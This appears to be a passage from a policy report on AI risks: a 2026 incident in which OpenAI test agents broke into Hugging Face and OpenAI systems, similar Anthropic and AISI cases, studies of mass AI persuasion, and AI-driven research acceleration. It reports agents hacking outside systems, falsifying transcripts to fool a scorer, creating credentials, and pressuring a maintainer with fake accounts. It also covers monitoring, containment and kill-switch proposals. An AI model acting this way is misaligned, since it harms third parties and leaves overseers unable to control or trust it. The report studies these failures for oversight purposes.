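The damage was modest for such a deep intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI (2026) later found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, one to relay traffic and another to store data. From 13 to 19 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. The incident was a deviation in severity, although an unusually long and elaborate one.

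### Who found out, and who investigated

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through its AI-assisted monitoring. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. To the company, the attack looked just like misuse by a criminal.

OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after that announcement. The company began stopping the test runs that day, identified the connection to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company first saw the incident mainly as a security problem and only later as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

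Wijk and Cotra work for METR, the evaluation group whose replication study was mentioned earlier, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI without pay, and the company gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI had first reported that the models broke in to steal test solutions, but they corrected part of that account. The agents seem mostly to have been looking for clues about how the scorer worked.

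OpenAI also set the limits of this investigation. It asked for an analysis only of events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the warning signs in May, the later break-in at OpenAI itself and the company's response. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators said they had noted any redactions that mattered to their conclusions. The public therefore has an independent account of only one week of the agents' behaviour, and has to rely on OpenAI to explain how its managers missed the earlier warning signs and the later break-in.

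The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, using the companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but warned that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones. It added in the summary that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The panel made no recommendations, but reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options.

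### The Anthropic and British incidents

Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between July and September 2026. Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and one of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The models' instructions told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. These cases are good evidence of recklessness but weak evidence that the models would knowingly attack a real target, because they had been told they were in a simulation.

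A test by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026 bears more directly on that question. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this did not lower the rate of attack, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This suggests that a mistaken belief about a simulation isn't the whole explanation, although the model may have treated the replay as a test too. Neither set of incidents gives much reason to think that the models had aims beyond finishing their tasks.

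Some agents at OpenAI tried to hide things. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied expressed clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained small successful falsifications. Whenever an agent gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, never a human. This is still deception, but much narrower than a plot against OpenAI's staff.

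### Whether the fault lies with the company or the model

Some critics think "loss of control" is the wrong description. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the system did what OpenAI built it to do. They say harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and barely enforces its rules. They want corporate liability instead of technical fixes to the model. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who dwell on the model's behaviour may end up building the company's defence.

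OpenAI's own findings give the critics a lot of support. The tests ran without its production safeguards or its monitoring of the agents' written reasoning. In a later experiment, running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though it had improved that monitoring with hindsight. The agents' persistence explains much of the rest of their behavior, since they rarely gave up on tasks, even ones that looked impossible.

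Tucker and colleagues also object to the human metaphors. The panel's brief includes a disclaimer that words such as "goal" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but later describes agents willingly making a "sacrifice" for the group. Tucker and colleagues regard an agent's written reasoning as text that is plausible given its training and input, not as a record of motives. They are right to ask for care, but the text is useful whether or not there is a mind behind it, because a monitor that reads "this is arguably unauthorized" just before an attack can act on the warning.

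Researchers told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The main evidence is OpenAI's finding that unauthorized communication and attempts to probe its infrastructure became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training reinforced the probing. A stronger sandbox would contain that tendency without removing it. Even a hundredfold reduction in the number of agents that try to break out does not guarantee safety when a company runs so many. If 1,000 out of 20,000 agents would try under weak safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten, and in July a single agent was enough to restart the message board.

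The two sides disagree less about what happened than about whom to blame and what to fix. Tucker and colleagues describe agents taking harmful shortcuts towards a fixed goal, which is close to what others mean by misalignment, and the panel itself put the security failures first. An honest investigation would cover both the agents' behaviour and the security failures. Liability, however, mostly takes effect after the damage is done, and it needs a defendant that can pay.

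People also disagree about how alarming the incident was. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts considered it far from the worst misbehaviour that safety researchers fear. In August, one of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. The limited harm supports the calmer view, but the agents kept going for more than two months after their first message, and OpenAI once repaired their main channel without understanding what it was for.

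### The mandate test, hour by hour

The table shows who knew about the agents at each stage. The last column shows when a hypothetical international body with unlimited powers would have made a difference.

| When | What the agents were doing | Who knew | What a body with full powers could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May to early June | Reaching the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI | Asked for an explanation, if OpenAI had to report such events |
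| 4 to 8 July | Crashing the package server | OpenAI's security team, which did not see the full significance | Delayed the restart of the tests |
| 8 July, evening | Rebuilding the message board | Nobody | Nothing, without live access to OpenAI's logs |
| 11 July, early morning to afternoon | Breaking into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | Nothing, without live access |
| 12 July | Spreading through Hugging Face's clusters, as many runs ended | Nobody at OpenAI | Very little, because most of the attack was over |
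| 13 to 16 July | Attacking OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face, then the police and the public, but not which model | Told every frontier developer to check its running tests |
| 19 to 20 July | Taking over an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI, then Hugging Face | Checked that the runs had really stopped |

The risk came from an unreleased model in a company's internal test, and no international organization is responsible for overseeing such tests. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes closest because it studies loss of control, but its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its mandate as strictly scientific and not policy-prescriptive.

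The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams could have passed a warning to its members, and INTERPOL could have passed one between police forces. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), is a useful public record but came too late to warn anyone, as it is dated 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's own announcement. An AI system wrote the summary, which carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

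No one was required to tell these organizations anything. Information Age reported that even the Australian government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June.

No international body could have demanded OpenAI's records, either. The outside investigators saw what OpenAI agreed to show them, and the UN panel worked from the companies' disclosures and published research. Hugging Face's report to law enforcement could have led to legal demands for evidence, but at first the police would not have known whom to ask. The official inquiries that Nguyen and colleagues list are all American: a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. These bodies can probably obtain more from OpenAI than any UN body could, but they began their inquiries after the event and are accountable only to American law and voters.

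None of these bodies could have ordered a halt either, except the Security Council, which would first have had to agree that a break-in at a software company threatened international peace. Hundreds of agents joined the attack within a day, and much of the attack had died down by the next morning because the agents' runs had ended. The Council held a meeting on AI more than two months later.

More staff or money would not have changed any of this, because the mandate test fails at its first question. A power to halt would not have been enough by itself either. If OpenAI had been obliged to report only serious harm, an agency would have heard on about 20 July, after the attack on Hugging Face. With a duty to report any unauthorized internet access by an agent, an agency might have heard in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. That broader duty would also produce many trivial reports,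 which someone would have to sort.

### Proposals for detection and emergency response

Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring service, based on public information and independent of AI companies. Its priorities would be collecting transcripts in which users report odd behaviour, watching for unexpected connections between computers, and comparing what agents tell their operators with what the agents do. It would also watch traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models, because an agent that depends on such a model has to keep contacting it. National AI safety institutes would help the service get confidential data. Bollinger and colleagues believe the service could start now with philanthropic money.

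Such a service would have had some public evidence to work with in July, because the agents used public websites to relay and store material and copied some private test data into a public dataset. But Hugging Face had its own logs of more than 17,000 events and still could not tell whose model had attacked it. Monitoring traffic to cloud providers would have helped less, because the agents were running inside the developer's own systems. Bollinger and colleagues accept that public information cannot reveal loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Their service would suit slower cases better, such as an agent inside a bank or ministry that gradually exceeds its instructions.

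OpenAI's own reforms call for a faster response. The company now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement-learning training and evaluations. When a severe alert goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems. These rules might well have stopped the July attack before it reached Hugging Face. But they are company policy, so OpenAI can change them, and other developers have no duty to adopt them.

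Two members of the US Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the incident. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. OpenAI could already stop its test runs but didn't know that it should, so a switch would do little without monitoring. Stopping a run also may not undo everything the agents have done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test in which another model found a key left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential for itself.

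RAND, an American policy research organization, has treated loss of control as a problem of emergency planning. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) calls for shared criteria for recognizing an incident, agreed procedures for raising the alarm, and containment measures prepared in advance. The events at OpenAI illustrate the need for alarm procedures, because staff had seen the warning signs in May but the people who needed to know did not hear of them.

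When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines instead. Any emergency plan should allow for this difficulty, since an international response team would face the same delay unless it had arranged access beforehand.

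The options are much worse if an AI system has already spread around the world. Another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), examines shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, and releasing specialized software to hunt the system down. According to the paper, none of these is likely to work reliably. The first two would also cut off hospitals, power grids and emergency responders.

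## Persuasion of large numbers of people by AI

Large-scale persuasion by AI means using AI systems to change what very many people believe or do, through conversations or messages that the systems write. A persuasive model doesn't have to copy itself or break into anything to do this, because people choose to talk to it.

AI persuasion most resembles ordinary argument, but one operator can run millions of conversations at once and hide its identity and purpose. It differs from false information because a chatbot can persuade people using only true claims. It also differs from targeted advertising, which selects an audience for a fixed message, because a chatbot can answer each person's objections. *Artificial Influence* (2023) was an early warning that AI persuasion could change mass opinion much faster than ideas spread from person to person.

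*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence and leaves people free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses people's reasoning, for example by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting facts. Deception, which deliberately causes false beliefs, is a form of manipulation. The distinction is sound but hard to apply, because one conversation can contain both rational persuasion and manipulation, and most experiments measure only how much people's views changed.

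### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In most of the experiments, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and rate the statement again. Researchers compare them with a control group that had no such conversation. The effect is the difference in average agreement, so a rise of ten points does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

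*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from British adults. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's views by 8.3 points, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point, which should ease some fears about messages tailored to each voter. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

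The more persuasive models and prompts tended to be less accurate. Across all conversations, 81% of the claims were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasized information. The most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would shift people's views by an estimated 15.9 points, with almost 30% of its claims inaccurate. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to make the models more persuasive, since a model told to fabricate information became no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that a chatbot that needs very many facts eventually runs out of good ones (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

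Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. Rules that apply only to the largest developers would therefore miss some persuasive models.

In a study published in Nature in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had over 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot for about six minutes before the 2024 presidential election. Science News reports that Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris one. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the shift was about ten points. The conversations rarely changed how people planned to vote.

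*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the chatbots' effect on American voters lasted a month. It contrasts these results with political advertising, which it estimates shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The comparison slightly favours the chatbots, because their effect was on feelings towards a candidate, which change more easily than votes. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), while voters in a real campaign might not.

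### Experts, advertisements and real actions

Studies in 2026 used stronger models and harder comparisons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI models still beat them by 4.6 points. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

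The models lost their advantage only when the researchers made them write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while an unrestricted model wrote 294 words in under a second. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted ones made about 12. People were almost completely unable to tell when their partner's claims were inaccurate.

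The effects mostly faded. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions or give money. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with an AI model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the fact-heavy prompt was the least effective of eight at getting people to sign. The conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the cause, but mostly increased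 action among those who did.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign videos in experiments with 19,145 people. On college fees for illegal immigrants, chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a video raised it by 13.5. Instructing GPT-4.1 to use many facts made it less persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues tested 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India and found that results differed between countries and between policy, finance and health. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it persuaded people, so a regulator could not judge a model's persuasiveness just by counting those tactics.

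### What a few points are worth in votes

All these experiments used paid participants, but a real campaign must first get voters to talk to its chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried this with an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (about 0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. If 130 million American adults saw the advertisement and responded at the same rate, they would have about 1.1 million conversations. Chen and colleagues assumed a lasting effect of five percentage points, which gives about 57,000 votes.

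An advertisement with that effect would probably not have decided even the close US presidential election of 2020, when Joe Biden's combined margin in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin was about 43,000 votes. Those states have only about 18 million adults, so showing the advertisement to all of them would have won about 8,000 votes, or changed the margin by 16,000 if every one of those voters switched sides.

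The result is very different if people already use the chatbot. The right-hand column below is for a hypothetical assistant with 50 million adult users, a tenth of whom discuss the election with it.

| | Chatbot that has to advertise | Assistant already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Adults reached | 130 million | 50 million |
| Share who hold a conversation | 0.9% | 10% |
| Conversations | 1.1 million | 5 million |
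| Votes won if 5% change their minds | 57,000 | 250,000 |
| Votes won if 2% do | 23,000 | 100,000 |
| Net votes, at 5%, if a rival wins 80% as many | 11,000 | 50,000 |

The assistant wins more than four times as many votes with no improvement in its arguments. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same point about digital content generally. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but is rarely that much more persuasive.

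The last row depends on the rival knowing that there is something to answer. If the owner of a popular assistant secretly tilted its answers, the rival might not respond. Exposing the tilt would probably reduce its effect, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a study from October 2026, found that people are harder to persuade when they think a model is biased. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their study of experts that even if every campaign had equal access to the best AI, developers could influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

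### From lost votes to catastrophe

A single stolen election is a serious harm, though voters can often reverse it at the next election. An operator who could steal elections repeatedly or in many countries would come closer to Chin's threshold of severe disruption to the political order, but the experiments do not show that anyone can do this.

Incitement to violence could kill many people much faster. Researchers cannot ethically test whether a chatbot can incite violence, and people's willingness to sign a petition is poor evidence of their willingness to attack a neighbour. The petition study still gives some cause for concern, because inciting violence would also mean getting people to act on views they already hold.

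The most plausible route to catastrophe is probably a gradual loss of society's ability to correct its mistakes, which depends on some people noticing an error and persuading others. If most people relied on a few assistants with the same hidden slant, voters, journalists and officials might all miss the same problem. A misaligned model might also persuade its own auditors that it was safe. Persuasion on this scale would take many conversations over years, and no study has yet measured whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or wear off.

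### Whether developers should track persuasion

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four risks, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, issued in April 2025, reduced the list to three risks and left out persuasion. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

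Under its new framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even on the company's list of risks for further research.

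OpenAI reasonably argues that persuasion is rarely irreversible, especially since its effects fade within months, but an election result stands even if voters later change their minds. Persuasion is also clearly measurable. OpenAI's earlier evaluation relied mainly on how persuasive raters thought a message was, which Chen and colleagues criticized in a 2025 study because people's impressions are a poor guide to real effects. That was a reason to replace the test with a better one. Testing is still needed alongside usage rules, because it shows how much harm the model could do if someone got around them.

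Other institutions do treat manipulation as a risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. By signing it, OpenAI agreed to assess a risk that its own framework left out. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation. The 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* found that nearly all the models tested persuaded a simulated voter more than half the time, but the voter was another AI model, so this is weak evidence about people.

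Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also required companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of notice on 1,500 British adults. The chatbot shifted people's views by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with one. Nearly everyone already knew it was an AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, and their views shifted by only 6.3 points. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that labels did not significantly change the persuasiveness of written messages either.

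However, warning people about a chatbot's intent does not always make it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot argued against people's conspiracy beliefs, and telling them in advance that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. The two results may differ because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants learned that the chatbot had been instructed to conceal its purpose, which could have made them suspicious.

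### The mandate test

The source of this risk lies partly in how a developer trains a model and partly in the hidden instructions of whoever uses it.

UNESCO's mandate comes close to covering the subject. Under its constitution, it is meant to promote "the free flow of ideas by word and image", and its 2023 guidelines on digital platforms cover both harmful content and freedom of expression. Under its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, states should ensure that people can tell whether they are dealing with an AI system, a kind of notice that had no effect in the experiments. UNESCO has staff who work on media and AI, but neither the guidelines nor the Recommendation is binding. The United States, where many frontier developers are based, announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

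The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is not responsible for persuasion by AI. It deals with how messages are transmitted, and its 2012 telecommunication regulations state that they do not address content. The ITU works with other standards bodies on ways to identify AI-generated images, sound and video. These could help expose a forged recording but would do little to stop a chatbot from persuading people with true facts.

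The UN human rights office has a broad mandate to promote and protect all human rights, including those in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The covenant protects the freedom to hold opinions without interference and requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites violence. In 1996, the committee of experts that monitors the covenant wrote that voters should form opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind". The office can investigate, report and advise, and it already works with technology companies on human rights. But the covenant binds states rather than companies, and China has never ratified it. Neither the office nor the committee can inspect a model or order a company to change it.

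Persuasion therefore differs from self-replication and loss of control, where no body clearly covers the source of the risk. UNESCO and the UN human rights office have partial mandates over persuasion, but they lack the powers described in the second and third questions.

### Why states might abuse a mandate over persuasion

There is a strong case against giving an international agency the power to police manipulation by AI. International organizations answer to governments, and many governments would like to silence their critics. In March 2022, Russia made spreading "false information" about its armed forces a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison, and it has used the law against people who opposed the invasion of Ukraine. An international rule against manipulation would give such governments a respectable justification for doing the same, and they would vote in the body that interpreted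 the rule. If inspectors could read chatbot transcripts to look for manipulation, they would also see what people say about politics in private.

The experiments strengthen this objection because the chatbots changed opinions largely by giving people information and arguments, which free societies are supposed to encourage. A limit on persuasiveness would apply equally to propagandists, charities seeking donations and health services correcting rumours. A rule against inaccurate claims would require someone to decide what is true, and governments are often parties to such disputes.

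Even a rule that seems neutral can raise fears of censorship. At the 2012 ITU conference in Dubai, states added an article to the telecommunication regulations asking governments to act against unsolicited bulk messages. The United States objected that spam is a form of content and that regulating it would open the way to regulating political speech. Partly for this reason, the United States and dozens of other countries refused to sign the treaty. A rule against mass automated persuasion would probably meet the same resistance.

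Supporters of international rules can reply that such rules need not judge opinions. A rule on covert automation could require anyone who runs persuasive chatbots on a large scale to disclose who pays for them and what instructions they have. It would apply to every cause, and people could still say whatever they liked. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to the EU's law on political advertising, which already requires advertisers to name their sponsors. They also recommend making disclosures binding and open to audit, because an operator could lie about its purpose.

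This reply answers much of the objection, but not all. A dissident may have good reason to run automated accounts anonymously, because a government that could demand the operator's name might arrest them. A foreign intelligence service would ignore the rule and run an open-weight model on its own computers. Honest campaigns would be the most likely to comply, but they are not the main danger.

A duty to test models is easier to defend because it falls on developers rather than speakers. Developers could measure how much a model changes people's views on a balanced set of issues, how many of its claims are false and whether it favours one side, and report the results. No one would need to read users' conversations or ban an argument. Governments could still disagree about which issues to include, but choosing them would give governments much less power than deciding what people may say. Some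 test records would need to stay secret, since data on which replies changed people's minds would also help train a more persuasive model. Britain's AI Security Institute, which funded the study of expert persuaders, does not release most of the transcripts, partly for that reason.

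## AI systems that speed up AI research

AI research automation means using AI systems to design, run and interpret AI research. It does not injure anyone directly, and much of what it produces is useful, but it could make AI progress dangerously fast. If models help build better models, which then help build even better ones, capabilities such as self-replication could arrive before anyone has tested for them or agreed on rules.

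An AI system that writes code carries out steps that a researcher has chosen, while one that leads research chooses most of the steps itself under human supervision. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sustaining feedback loop, which is a property of the whole research process, as AI progress that keeps accelerating even if the number of researchers, the computing power for training and other outside inputs stop growing.

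People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for all of these. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and adds, "We are not there yet." Cunningham and colleagues point out that machines able to design better machines may not cause an intelligence explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the last, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that they "unquestionably" would.

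### How much of the work AI does

AI's contribution to AI research is easiest to measure in code. Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and more than 90% according to the company's securities filing in October. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, notes that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But Kwa infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

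In September, Anthropic tried to measure AI's role across its research and development in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's involvement on a six-level scale from none to full autonomy. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

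The rise is probably too large to be an accident of the ratings, but the exact figure may be wrong because Claude was rating Claude's work. The share of the work that AI does is also not the same as the gain in speed. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only 1.35 times as fast.

### Choosing experiments

A researcher's judgment about which experiments to run is harder to automate than coding, and harder to measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgment on eight open-ended tasks, in areas such as curating training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments on a single H100 processor, with a budget of 40 hours of computing. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least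 two on each task, and their best attempt on each task was the baseline.

The main score is the computing time the expert needs to reach a certain result, divided by the computing time the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

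The quality of the final results, however, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Models have become much quicker at matching an expert's result, but their lead over the expert is growing far more slowly. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, though none of the experts' submissions did either. The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's score fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The benchmark also does not test choosing a research problem, which may be the hardest part of research to automate.

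### How much faster the research goes

The best outside evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

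This estimate rests mainly on a score that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

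Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's public account had also been more reassuring than its private one. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in private the company's central estimate was just below two and that it considered a higher figure plausible.

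People's estimates of how much AI helps their own work vary widely. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. The reported gain in speed was larger, at three times, presumably because people used some of the saved time on less valuable tasks. Anthropic's staff reported roughly a fourfold productivity gain from the model Claude Mythos Preview, but such answers are unreliable. METR (2026) had judged an earlier survey of the company's staff to be weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and people's general difficulty in judging their own productivity.

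Even a correct figure for productivity would not show how much faster the models improve. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of about fortyfold, ten times what it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up researchers' labour about fivefold would be enough. METR's later estimate fits the lower guess better, since nobody has reported a gain close to fortyfold.

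### A simple growth model

Better AI adds to the research effort, but later improvements take more work because the easy ones come first. The acceleration can sustain itself only if the research effort grows faster than the work required for further improvements.

A standard economic model of innovation relates software capability, A, to research effort, L. Capability can be measured, for example, by how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given quality. Each year, A increases by L^λ × A^(1 − β), where λ is the return to research effort and β is how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β). If AI supplies the research effort, so that L grows in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β).

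Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. When A doubles, the extra effort raises the growth rate by 52%, but ideas also become harder to find, which then cuts the rate by 29%. Growth ends up about 7% faster, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If λ is 0.4, each doubling takes about 7% longer. In the table, the first doubling is set to take a year and β stays at 0.5.

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.4 |
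|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 11.2 months | 12 months | 12.9 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 7.5 years | 10 years | 13.9 years |

Small differences in λ therefore have large effects eventually, but an observer who timed the first two doublings probably could not tell the columns apart. In the left-hand column, capability also becomes infinite after about 15 years, which is impossible, so λ − β would have to fall at some point.

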